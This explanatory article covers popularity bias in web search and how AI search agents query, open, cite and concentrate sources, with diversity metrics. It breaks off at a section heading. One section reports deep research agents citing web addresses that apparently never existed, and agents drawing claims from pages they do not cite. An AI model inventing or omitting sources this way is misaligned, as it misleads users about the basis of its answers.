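# Long-tail retrieval by AI agents and popularity bias

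## How popularity shapes what people find

Long-tail retrieval means finding and using sources that few people visit and few other sites link to. It now matters in practice because of AI search agents, which are language models that write their own queries, read the results, and decide whether to search again before answering. A person usually opens a page or two near the top of a list, while an agent can open dozens. An agent could therefore bring a county archive or a hobbyist's careful measurements into an answer that would otherwise rest on a few famous sites, but it could just as easily bring in unreliable claims. What it finds depends largely on how popularity already shapes the lists it searches, which engineers designed for people.

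Chris Anderson popularised the phrase "long tail" in a 2004 *Wired* article about online shops, which can afford to stock books and films that almost nobody buys. On the web, the long tail is the many sources that each get little traffic or few links. The political scientist Matthew Hindman's book manuscript *Voice, Equality, and the Internet* reports the standard estimate that the share of pages with K incoming links is proportional to K to the power −2.1. Pages with 1,000 links are thus about 126 times rarer than pages with 100, and most pages have hardly any. No single page in the tail matters much, but the total can be large. For example, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith estimated that niche titles made up 36.7% of Amazon's book sales by 2008.

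Several biases keep readers from reaching items in the long tail, and people often confuse them. Suppose a homeowner searches for a way to get rid of Japanese knotweed. The search engine ranks a lifestyle magazine's thin article first, because thousands of sites link to the magazine, and ranks a university's ten-year field trial fourteenth. This ranking is an example of popularity bias, a system's tendency to show popular items more than their relevance or quality warrants. The homeowner opens the magazine article, but would have opened the field trial if it had been first, because of position bias, a reader's tendency to choose an item based on its place in a list.

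Some months later a neighbour asks what people generally do about knotweed. The homeowner names the magazine's weedkiller as the usual method because it comes to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this availability bias in 1973, finding that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Their participants tended to say that more English words begin with K than have K as the third letter. The reverse is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter.

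The biases arise in different places (the ranking, the reader and the memory), so correcting one does not correct the others. An agent that reads fifty results in full may avoid most of the position bias but still be affected by the popularity bias, because the search engine chose those fifty results.

### Links, clicks and the loop between them

The first generation of search engines, such as AltaVista, ranked pages mainly by the words on them. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, added a measure called PageRank, which treats each link as a vote and gives more weight to the votes of sites that have many votes themselves. Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure*, computed it for more than 200 million web domains in its usual form:

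R(i) = α/N + (1 − α) × Σ R(j)/L(j)

Here R(i) is the score of site i and N is the number of sites. The sum runs over every site j that links to i, and L(j) is the number of sites that j links to, so each site's score is divided equally among the sites it links to. A site with a score of 0.02 contributes 0.005 to each target if it has four outgoing links, but only 0.00002 if it has a thousand. The constant α, commonly 0.15, is the probability that an imaginary surfer jumps to a random site instead of following a random link. R(i) is the share of this surfer's visits that go to i. Because the scores depend on one another, the computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they settle.

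Quality is hard to measure directly and links are easy to count, so PageRank uses links as a proxy, on the assumption that they reflect quality well enough. Cho and Roy (2004) explain in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity* that a link suggests somebody found the page interesting, and that a link from an important page deserves more weight because such pages tend to go through more editing.

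Clicks are the other way popularity affects ranking. A search company can record which result people open for a query, how long they hover over a link, and how quickly they come back from the page, then move results up or down accordingly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the remedies ruling in the US government's antitrust case against Google, made some of the details public. According to its passages on ranking data, which Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) collects, Google trains a component called Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, which would take Bing more than 17 years to receive. Two exhibits also suggest that Google has a popularity signal based on visits in its Chrome browser and the number of links to a page.

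That last point is weakly supported, because the judge had heard no testimony about the popularity signal and declined to say more about it. Search Engine Roundtable also warns that the documents may not describe Google Search as it works today. There is much less doubt that clicks in general are important. The court ordered Google to share some of its click data with qualified competitors, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* quotes the court's description of that data as the "raw material that Google uses to improve search services".

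What people click depends heavily on how far down the results they look. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) summarizes studies published between 2003 and 2023, which found that people rarely look past the first ten results, and often not past the first three. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006) analysed 7 million queries that people sent to AltaVista in the autumn of 2001. Clicks were inversely proportional to the result page number raised to the power 1.63. By that formula, the second page of ten results gets about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth page about 2% as many.

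The AltaVista log is 25 years old and groups results into pages of ten, so it cannot show the drop from first place to third. It also doesn't isolate position bias, because better results tend to rank higher and a reader who stops at the second result may have found the answer. Experimenters have to shuffle the results to separate the effect of position from that of quality. Result pages have also changed since then, and for many queries an AI-written answer now appears above the list.

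Links and search rankings reinforce each other. A page with more links ranks higher, so more people see it. Some of those people run websites and link to it, which raises its ranking further. Clicks have the same effect faster, because people don't need to build a web page to click.

A one-link lead can be enough to start the loop, as an invented example shows. Two pages, A and B, answer the same question equally well, but A has 11 links and B has 10. Each month 1,000 people search for the topic, and the search engine puts the page with more links at the top. Of those people, 700 open the top result and 300 open the second, and one in a hundred later links to the page they read. A therefore gains seven links a month and B gains three. After a year A has 95 links and B has 46, and someone comparing the link counts would reasonably conclude that A is twice as good.

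If there were no search engine and people found the pages only by following links, visits would divide in proportion to the links each page already has. The same 120 new links would then leave A with about 74 links and B with about 67, so A's lead would stay at 10%. In this toy case, the ranking turns a small lead into an overwhelming one. The real web is more complicated, and researchers have argued for over two decades about whether the same thing happens there.

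### Do search engines concentrate attention?

In *Shaping the web*, an argument first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) held that search engines systematically exclude some sites and types of site in favour of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They called this a political problem as well as a technical one, because the web's value as a public good depended on its breadth.

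Hindman measured this concentration and named it "Googlearchy", the rule of the most heavily linked. The study covered six political topics, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. For each topic, Hindman's team took 200 prominent sites from Google and another 200 from Yahoo's directory, and used a program to follow links outward from each list, three steps deep. The twelve crawls collected about 3 million pages, which a trained classifier sorted into relevant and irrelevant. In nine of the crawls, the ten most-linked sites received more than half of all links to relevant sites. Subgroups showed the same pattern, with a few dominant sites among those opposing abortion and a few among those supporting abortion rights.

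This establishes that links are concentrated, but not that search engines are to blame, because a few sites would have dominated the web anyway. To investigate the cause, Cho and Roy first downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the links. The 20% of pages that began with the most links gained more than 70% of the new ones, and the bottom 60% gained practically none. But heavily linked pages would also attract more links from people who follow links instead of searching, and nobody can rerun the web without search engines, so they turned to a model.

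In the model, P is the fraction of web users who like a page, and Q is the fraction who would like it if they saw it, which serves as the page's quality. Popularity grows as

dP/dt = (r/n) × Pᵏ × (Q − P)

where n is the number of users and r sets the overall amount of traffic. Everything turns on the exponent k. If people only follow links, visits are proportional to popularity and k is 1. If people only use a search engine, k is 9/4. Cho and Roy got that figure by combining two measurements: clicks fall with rank to the power 3/2, and rank in turn falls with PageRank to the power 3/2. Take one page that 90% of users like and another that 10% like. Surfers visit the first nine times as often as the second. Searchers visit it 140 times as often.

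A new page takes much longer to become popular through search than through surfing. Cho and Roy started with an excellent page that one user in 100 million knew and liked. With surfing, nearly everyone liked it after 25 units of time. With search, this took 1,650 units, or 66 times as long. For the same total traffic, the page's popularity at first grew about 2,000 times more slowly with search than with surfing. Almost all of the 1,650 units passed before the page reached the visible part of the list, and it then became universally popular almost at once.

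Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested the prediction against traffic data by measuring how steeply visits rose with links across 28,164 sites. If people found sites only by following links, a site with ten times the links should get ten times the visits. With search, the expected multiple was about 178 using Cho and Roy's exponents, or about 63 using exponents that Fortunato and colleagues re-measured. Traffic was less concentrated than links. A site with ten times the links got roughly six times the visits, at least over the part of the curve that a single exponent could describe.

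Fortunato and colleagues explain the observed traffic by the fact that people search for specific things. Cho and Roy had assumed that every user saw the same list of results. Fortunato and colleagues found that the number of pages matching a real query varied over seven orders of magnitude, and that small result sets were far more common than large ones. A page that ranks millionth on the whole web may rank first among the forty that mention a particular model of accordion. When they simulated searches with realistic result sets and ranked pages only by PageRank, the simulation reproduced the observed traffic over four orders of magnitude.

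That is a strong result, but the data behind it have gaps. The traffic figures came from people who had installed a toolbar made by the company Alexa, and they counted all visits, including those unrelated to search. The share due to search engines therefore had to be inferred from how well the model fit. Nikolov and colleagues later studied 2.4 billion clicks that users of Yahoo's toolbar made in 2014 and 2015. Their data showed where each click came from, so they could examine search traffic separately. They found that attention as a whole followed the rich-get-richer structure of the web more closely than the 2006 figures implied. They had expected search engines to be the most biased toward popular sites because of PageRank, but search engines sent people to those sites less than the other platforms did. For news sites, the bias was higher on every platform, and the platforms differed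 less.

Hindman was unimpressed by this exchange, and argues in the manuscript that whether search engines make things slightly better or slightly worse, nobody has disputed that a few sites get most of the links and visits. That is fair, but the slight difference search engines make is what matters to someone deciding whether to search or browse.

Differences in the kind of query explain most of the disagreement about how popularity shapes what people find. Broad queries about prominent subjects tend to return the same few sites. *Searching for Elected Officials* reports an audit that ran daily Google searches for every member of the US House of Representatives from September to December 2020. Seven domains, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2% of about 302 million results. A crowdsourced audit in the Columbia Journalism Review likewise found that platforms made people's top results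 more alike, in a winner-takes-most pattern that generally favoured national news organisations. Politicians' names and news topics are very different from niche queries such as the one about the accordion.

The book chapter *Does Google shape what we know?* cites a study in which almost half of all uses of search were "navigational", meaning that people typed the name of a site they already knew in order to get to it. These searches send a lot of traffic to famous sites, but the ranking doesn't influence which site people choose. Popularity bias does the most harm on queries that match thousands of decent pages when the searcher has no particular page in mind, such as the knotweed query. An agent that breaks such a question into narrow queries could, through the mechanism Fortunato and colleagues describe, reach quite different pages with the same search engine.

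### When popularity is a fair sign of quality

Popularity bias matters because popular pages are not reliably the best ones. Popularity is sometimes a good guide to quality. A restaurant full of locals, for example, is probably worth trying. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model for finding out when popularity is a good guide.

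The simulation gave each of a fixed number of items a random quality between 0 and 1, then ran through a million choices, one after another. With probability β, the chooser went by popularity, and the chance of picking an item was proportional to its popularity rank raised to the power −α. A higher α concentrated these choices more narrowly on the top-ranked items. Otherwise the chooser went by quality, and the chance of picking an item was proportional to its quality. The simulation was repeated 1,000 times for each combination of α and β.

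If everyone judges quality, the average quality of what they choose is 2/3. If everyone follows the crowd, it is 1/2, the same as picking at random, because the early favourites became popular by chance. A moderate amount of crowd-following did better than none. Average quality peaked at α = 1 with β at about 0.4, where roughly two choices in five followed the crowd. The independent choosers push good items up the list, and the followers, who still look some way down it, push those items further up.

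The benefit disappears if either setting changes much. When α was small, followers spread so evenly over the list that their choices only diluted the judgement of the independent choosers. At α = 2, followers concentrated on the top few items, and the ranking became fixed before the independent choosers had corrected its early mistakes. Human readers who stop at the third result seem closer to the α = 2 case.

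Experiments with people show a similar effect. Nematzadeh and colleagues describe a music site that Matthew Salganik and colleagues built to test how songs become hits. When visitors could not see what others had downloaded, their combined choices ranked the songs reliably. When they could see the download counts, songs that were lucky early on stayed successful, and the ranking no longer reflected quality. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a related model, in which users can identify the best item only within a small random subset. Careless use of popularity can still ruin the ranking, but if the system uses popularity wisely and users make a small effort to discriminate between items, the popularity ranking comes to match the quality ranking perfectly.

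In all of this work, popularity carries information only because somebody looked at the thing itself. A link to a field trial from a botanist who read it is evidence about the trial, but if a blogger just linked to the first result on Google, the link mostly reflects Google's ranking.

The models have another limit, which is serious for anyone looking for facts. Nematzadeh and colleagues define quality as the chance that a user picks an item without knowing how popular it is, which is a measure of appeal. Appeal is arguably all that matters for music. But a moving and entirely false story about a cancer cure may also be very appealing, in which case a popularity ranking that works perfectly will put it at the top. Popularity can indicate reliability only where the people clicking and linking can tell true from false.

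### Obscure sources and fringe claims

How popular a source is and how reliable it is are therefore separate questions, and every combination of answers occurs.

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Popular** | A national health service's page on measles | A neo-Nazi site denying the Holocaust, while Google ranked it first |
| **Obscure** | A county geologist's scanned records of local wells | A home-made page, with almost no links to it, selling apricot kernels as a cancer cure |

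The neo-Nazi site is a real case. Bradshaw (2019), in *Disinformation optimised*, recalls that in December 2016 Google returned it as the top result for the question of whether the Holocaust really happened. That made the site as prominent as possible to people who asked the question, but it didn't make the site's claims any truer. Ranking can move a page from the bottom row to the top, but not from the right column to the left.

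Mainstream search rankings do some useful sorting of popular sites by reliability. *Searching for Elected Officials* found that Google placed reliable news above unreliable news. Rankings have much less information to work with for obscure pages. Hindman compared links with visits across a large sample of sites and found a correlation of 0.70 overall, but only 0.12 once the 500 most-visited sites were excluded. If the number of links to an obscure page barely predicts its traffic, it is unlikely to be a good guide to the page's accuracy. Telling the well records from the apricot kernels therefore requires reading the pages.

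Content is fringe when it makes claims that competent sources on the subject reject or do not support, however popular the page is. Most fringe content belongs in the right-hand column, in both rows, and some of it has an enormous audience. That column also includes pages that are unreliable without being fringe, such as one that gets the date of a famous battle wrong. The well records are not fringe, even though nobody reads them, because any geologist would accept their contents.

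A few fringe claims come from careful work by competent people. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, while most specialists blamed stress and acid. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

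## How AI agents search and how far they read

What an AI agent finds depends on how it searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes three actions an agent can take: search, fetch and stop. A search takes a query and returns a short list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. A fetch takes an address and returns the text of that page. The agent goes back and forth between searching and fetching until it stops and writes its answer.

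Suppose the homeowner with the knotweed asks an agent for help and explains that the plant is coming up beside a stream, that a neighbour strongly recommends weedkiller, and that it has to be gone for good. The agent could answer from its training but decides to search. It sends two queries at once, "Japanese knotweed long-term control" and "herbicide near watercourse rules", which engineers call query fan-out. From the two lists of results, it opens a government page on herbicides and a gardening article that mentions injecting the stems. It then searches for "knotweed stem injection field trial", opens one more page, decides it has enough information, and writes an answer with four links, including one to a page it never opened.

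Real agents differ at every step, starting with whether they search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825 of them, Grok-4.3 for 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584 and GPT-5.3-chat for 140. Users had sent these prompts to ChatGPT, which had searched the web for half of them.

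Part of the difference comes from the instructions that companies write for their models. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts it searched for fell from 634 to 478. That was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat searched for, so the model matters too. GPT-5.3-chat consulted no web pages for 86% of the prompts, so how deeply it reads matters only for the rest.

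When agents do search, they shorten the user's request. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People typing into a search box usually use two to four. In everyday use, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, whereas Claude sent one at a time and could use each list of results to write the next query. When Amani and colleagues accessed the models through the companies' APIs, only GPT-5.3-chat still sent several at once. Whether a model does this therefore probably depends more on how the company sets up its product than on the model itself.

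### Many short lists

*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) notes that an agent can read all hundred results of a query or rewrite the query dozens of times, which takes computation instead of patience. People who write about AI search often assume that agents do read much further down the results than people, but records of agents' behavior look rather different.

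The best records from everyday use come from the same study by Amani and colleagues. They recruited 613 people who used European data protection law to obtain their own chat histories and then donated them. The histories contain 171,264 conversations, including the agents' queries, the results and the citations.

| Platform | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Results per prompt | Share of results cited |
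|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 34.1% |

Each prompt returns well more than the handful of results that a person looks at, but the individual lists are short. On three of the four platforms, the average list is no longer than an ordinary page of ten Google results. The ten-year field trial in the knotweed example ranked fourteenth, so an average list would barely include it on ChatGPT and would exclude it on the other three platforms.

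Even the totals are somewhat high, because they equal the number of queries multiplied by the length of the lists and so appear to count a page twice if two queries return it. ChatGPT's figure of 43 covers only the turns for which the histories recorded the queries. Across all 42,273 turns in which ChatGPT searched, the average was about 28 results.

A few sites supply a large share of the results in these lists. The ten most frequent domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. For the 1,000 test prompts, the shares were 47.8% for ChatGPT and 29% for Grok. The most common sites also vary by company. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's, while the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu was prominent only on DeepSeek.

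Chat histories show how many results came back, but not how many the agent's software requested. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests to DeepResearchGym, an open-source search service that outside developers connect to their agents. Each request specifies a retrieval depth, which is the number of results to retrieve for one query, from 1 to 100.

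The researchers used a language model to sort a sample of multi-query sessions by purpose. Fact-seeking sessions, which made up 89% of the sample, had a mean depth of 7.7. The mean was 37 for how-to sessions and 25 for those that called for reasoning, such as comparing options. Weighted by share of sessions, the overall mean is about ten, or one traditional page of results.

The how-to figure is the best evidence that agents read deeply. Since the maximum depth was 100, a mean of 37 requires at least 30% of how-to sessions to have asked for more than ten results. But how-to sessions were just 4% of the sample, and the agents do not seem to have chosen the depth to suit the question. About 92% of all sessions used a depth of exactly 1, 5 or 10, and only 1.35% changed it during the session. Ning and colleagues conclude that many developers fix the number in advance. The 14.44 million requests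 came from 558 internet addresses, an average of about 26,000 each, so the gap between how-to and fact-seeking sessions may partly reflect the settings of a few heavy users.

Agents vary their queries much more than their depth. Almost half of the sessions in the full log had a single query, but the multi-query sessions in the sample averaged about four. In older logs of human searches, sessions averaged 1.7 queries, and 78% had only one. Four queries at a depth of 7.7 yield about 31 results, which is in the same range as the number in the donated conversations.

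How many of the 31 are new depends on how the agent changes its query. Ning and colleagues measured the overlap between consecutive lists as the number of shared documents divided by the number of distinct documents across the two lists. The overlap averaged 78% after a near-repeat of the previous query, 23% after a narrower query and 7% after a switch to another side of the topic. For lists of ten, those overlaps mean roughly one, six and nine new pages. Near-repeats made up about a third of all changes, and their share reached 43% by the ninth step in fact-seeking sessions, so an agent can send many queries and see few new pages.

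Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, saw similar loops in small open-source agents. They recorded every query the agents wrote while working through about 205,000 questions, and gave the agents three documents per query. The largest agent averaged about two searches per open-ended research question. A few runs went on far longer, up to 186 rounds, whereas people tend to give up after two or three reformulations.

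The agents also used their extra searches differently from people. In an older log of human searches, people often went on to ask for more results for the same query, and so read deeper into the list. The agents could not do this, because repeating a query returned the same three documents. They mostly rewrote the query or went back to an earlier one word for word.

Developers have reasons to keep lists of search results short. Every result adds to the text the model has to process, and extra results can be a distraction. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), accuracy rose up to three results per query, then fell as more were added. The test agents in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) received five per search. More rounds of searching don't always help either. *AutoSearch* (2026) reports that the best number depends on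 the question and the model.

Search providers also impose limits. For years, a program could add "num=100" to the address of a Google search and get 100 results at once instead of ten. Search Engine Journal's *Google Modifies Search Results Parameter Affecting SEO Tools* dates the first reports of trouble to around 10 September 2025. Two days later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Dropping 100 Search Results Parameter* (2025), the option worked about half the time. Google's only explanation, which Whitey (2025) quoted on a webmasters' forum, was that the option "is not something that we formally support".

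SerpApi sells Google results to software developers, and its customers could once request anything from 10 to 100 results per page, according to its *Google Experiments With Restricting Results Per Page*. O'Hara's *Minimum amount of results per page across SerpApi's supported Google engines* (2022), in a version from December 2025, confirms that Google has permanently discontinued the option.

A program now generally has to make ten requests to get Google's top 100 results. This change most visibly affected companies that track where websites rank, but it also applies to any agent that gets its results from Google. With the same ten requests, an agent could read the top ten results for ten different queries.

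### Why a narrow query can reach an obscure page

Ten short lists may work better for finding obscure pages, if the queries are specific enough. A hypothetical search engine might find the pages that match a query and sort them purely by links. The knotweed field trial has more links than 60% of the pages on any aspect of knotweed. A broad query that matches 200,000 pages puts it at about place 80,000, where no person or agent will see it. A query about stem injection beside streams matches only 20 pages and puts it at about place 8 or 9, inside a list of ten. The trial ranks higher because it has fewer competitors, even though it is no more popular. Fortunato and colleagues described this mechanism.

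Many newer search engines, including DeepResearchGym, don't require the words to match. They convert the query and every page into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and return the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A specific query has much the same effect as in keyword search. "Japanese knotweed" is close to a huge number of general articles, while a query about stem injection beside streams is closest to the few pages on that topic.

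Agents tend to narrow their queries as they search. Amani and colleagues had a language model rate how precisely each query named times, places and particular people or things, and the ratings rose from one round to the next. In the DeepResearchGym logs, 22% of changes narrowed the query and 9% broadened it. Agents immediately followed almost half of the broader queries with a narrower one.

When an agent narrows a query, the words it adds often appear in pages it has already retrieved, as "stem injection" did in the gardening article. Ning and colleagues reran the logged queries and compared the new words in each query with the text that earlier queries had returned. In the narrowed queries, 78% of the added words were already in that text. The overlap doesn't prove that the agents took the words from there, because a common word could match by chance.

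If agents do pick up their vocabulary this way, the popular pages that answer the first, broad query supply the terms for the narrower ones that follow. An agent could then miss a field trial that calls the plant only by its Latin name, *Reynoutria japonica*, even after several rounds of increasingly precise searches, especially if the search engine relies on matching words.

### Listed but not opened

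An agent may still overlook a page in the list. In 2025, agents quickly settled for the first adequate option, which economists call satisficing. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) gave agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash tasks such as taking out a subscription on a copy of an Austrian news site. The agents never scrolled past the second screenful. When identical advertisements with buttons appeared on both sides of the page, the agents always clicked the left one.

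In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, but a business's position in the search results had only a modest effect. These tests covered shopping and clicking and used models that are now well out of date, so they are weak evidence of how current agents do research.

Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, studied two much newer agents as they compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Each agent wrote 18 reports, and the runs averaged 12.5 queries. The agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra opened official documents, mostly the companies' own filings, and often searched inside them for terms such as capital expenditures. It cited seven sources per report, and only 21 different sources across all 18 reports. The agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 never used its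 tool for opening pages and wrote entirely from the search results. It cited 35 sources per report, and 391 different sources in total.

The Anthropic agent drew on a much wider range of sources, and any two of its reports had on average only 5% of them in common. But it saw only as much of each source as the search tool returned, so its higher citation count doesn't show that it read more. The experiment covered a single task about two exhaustively documented companies, and the agents had different tools and settings, so the contrast may not hold for other subjects.

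In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), agents often didn't open a page containing the answer, even when the researchers placed it first in the search results. The agents were built on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, and tested on about 25 questions that each model had previously got wrong. They saw a title and a 500-character preview for each result and could open any page.

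Giving the agents the decisive passage instead of an irrelevant one raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, lengthening the lists of search results from five to twenty found more of the right documents but barely changed accuracy. These agents often failed because they had not read the documents listed, rather than because the list was too short.

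The order of the results matters for the same reason. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could know the answers in advance. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was neutral. The agent had three actions, enough to search once and open two documents. Moving the misleading document from below the correct one to the top raised the rate of wrong answers for all ten models, by 8 to 66 percentage points, although missing responses make the result for one model unreliable.

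When the researchers instead gave each model the full text of all the evidence, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5's results show why: with the misleading document on top, it opened the correct one in 58 of 200 trials and never answered wrongly in those, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't open it. Opening the correct document didn't always prevent errors, since MiniMax M2.5 was still wrong in about two thirds of the trials where it did so. The limit of three actions is also much tighter than a research agent would normally have.

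Agents may be less swayed by position than people are. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and agents chose from 48 songs listed in random order, and the people favoured the early positions more strongly. This may not carry over to search, because judging from a snippet whether a page is worth opening is harder than choosing a song from a list in full view.

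### What the agent cites

In the last step, the agent cites only a minority of the pages it retrieved. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek cited between three and five pages per answer, and Grok cited fewer than one. The share of results cited ranged from 1.8% on Grok to 34.1% on DeepSeek. But citations do not show everything an agent used. When Amani and colleagues checked each claim in the answers against the retrieved pages, they found that between 14% and 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had support only in pages the agent had retrieved but not cited.

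Amani and colleagues also found that the cited pages came from more popular domains than the retrieved pages as a whole. They measured popularity by Tranco rank, a website's place in a public list of the million most popular domains. The few addresses that the models supplied from memory were on especially popular domains. The researchers describe the cited domains as more "authoritative", but Tranco rank measures only popularity. So even if the search retrieves an obscure page, the model may not cite it, and the user may see no sign of it.

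Deep research agents, which run many rounds of search to write a long report, cite more web pages than ordinary models with web search. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the web addresses that ten AI systems cited in response to 100 research questions. OpenAI's deep research agent cited 41 addresses per question and Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113. The other eight systems, ordinary models with web search, cited between 3 and 24.

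Many of those addresses did not resolve. For OpenAI's agent, 6.6% pointed to pages that had once existed and 3.5% had apparently never existed, for a total of 10.1%. For Google's agent, the figures were 5.2% and 13.3%, for a total of 18.5%. A typical report from Google's agent therefore contained about 21 broken links, of which about 15 had apparently never existed.

Both agents date from 2025, and the fault is fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave three other models a tool for checking links, the share of addresses confirmed as broken fell below 1%. Invented addresses were also rare in the donated conversations, at 1–2% of citations.

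The split between dead and invented links is less certain than the total. Rao and colleagues classed a broken link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. But the archive has gaps, so a real page that disappeared before it was archived would count as invented. This is most likely for pages that hardly anyone visited or linked to. Overall, though, they expect their figures to be underestimates, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors.

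## How source diversity and concentration are measured

The same list of citations can look varied by one measure and concentrated by another, so an audit's conclusion depends partly on which measure the researchers chose and what they counted as one source.

### How popular the cited sites are

Most audits measure popularity by Tranco rank. *Tranco* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2018) originally combined four commercial rankings that define popularity differently. Alexa and Quantcast estimated visits, Cisco Umbrella counted the IP addresses that looked up each domain, and Majestic counted links. The four lists contained about 2.82 million sites in total, but only about 70,000 appeared in all four. The combined list changed by 0.6% a day, while about half of Alexa's list changed daily.

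Researchers usually summarise a set of citations by the median rank of the cited sites. The mean can mislead because a few very obscure sites pull it up. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, report a mean rank of 41,428 for Google's results but a median of 746. Grok cited more popular sites than Bing returned when compared by mean rank, but slightly less popular ones when compared by median rank.

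The median can also mislead, because sites outside the top million have no rank and are usually left out. Kirsten and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search. The median rank of the sites it cited was 1,124, against 2,352 for Google's organic (unpaid) results, so it seemed to prefer more popular sites. But 19% of its sites were outside the top million, compared with 11% of Google's. It cited both more famous sites and more obscure ones, and the median reflected only the famous ones. Ranking the unranked sites below all the others would fix this.

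A simpler measure is the share of citations that fall outside the top k sites:

share outside k = citations to sites ranked below k or not ranked / all citations

This measure shows how much an engine relies on sites other than the most famous when k is a thousand, and how far it reaches into the long tail when k is a million. It counts every citation, but the million cutoff is unreliable. Alexa warned that its ranks below 100,000 were not statistically meaningful, so a small site can move across the cutoff without any real change in its audience.

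Both measures also rank the domain rather than the page. A YouTube video with eleven views gets YouTube's rank, so an agent that finds it appears to have chosen a very popular source.

### Two indices that disagree

Concentration is about how unevenly an engine spreads its citations, whether or not the sites are famous. The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, is the usual measure. Arrange the N cited sites from least to most cited, and let xᵢ be the number of citations to site i:

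G = Σ (2i − N − 1) × xᵢ / (N × Σ xᵢ)

The index is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations, and close to 1 if one site out of many gets them all.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σ sᵢ²

If sᵢ is site i's share of all citations, then H = Σsᵢ² is the chance that two citations picked at random, with replacement, go to the same site. 1/H is the number of equally cited sites that would give the same H.

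Suppose an engine cites two sites five times each. An update then makes it cite ten obscure sites as well, once each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sites cited | 2 | 12 |
| Total citations | 10 | 20 |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.33 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Equivalent number of equal sites (1/H) | 2 | 6.7 |

Two sites each received half of the citations until ten much smaller sites joined them, which cut the two sites' shares to a quarter each. This change raised concentration as measured by the Gini index but lowered it by more than two thirds as measured by the Herfindahl index. Both calculations are correct. The Gini index rose because it measures inequality among the cited sites, and the original two were perfectly equal, whereas the Herfindahl index fell because it depends on how large a share the biggest sites hold.

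The disagreement comes from the sites that the engine did not cite before the update. If the first calculation includes the ten obscure sites, with zero citations each, the Gini index falls from 0.83 before the update to 0.33 after it. But there is no natural list of sites that an engine could have cited. Including every site on the web would make the index almost exactly 1 both before and after.

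The Herfindahl index is the safer of the two measures for judging whether agents spread their attention beyond a few famous sites, but it is rather insensitive to the long tail. After the update, the ten obscure sites receive half the citations but account for only a sixth of the index.

The number of citations also affects both indices. An engine that has made only ten citations cannot have a Herfindahl index below 0.1, even if each citation is to a different source. Zhang and colleagues collected about a million citations from Microsoft's Copilot and 62,420 from Grok, and suspect that low citation counts partly explain why Grok and Gemini had lower Gini indices than ordinary search engines. They also recalculated the indices on 1,000 random resamples of the queries, and for three of the six AI engines, the difference from Google could easily have been due to chance. Comparing equal-sized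 samples of citations would remove much of the effect of citation counts.

### How far two lists overlap

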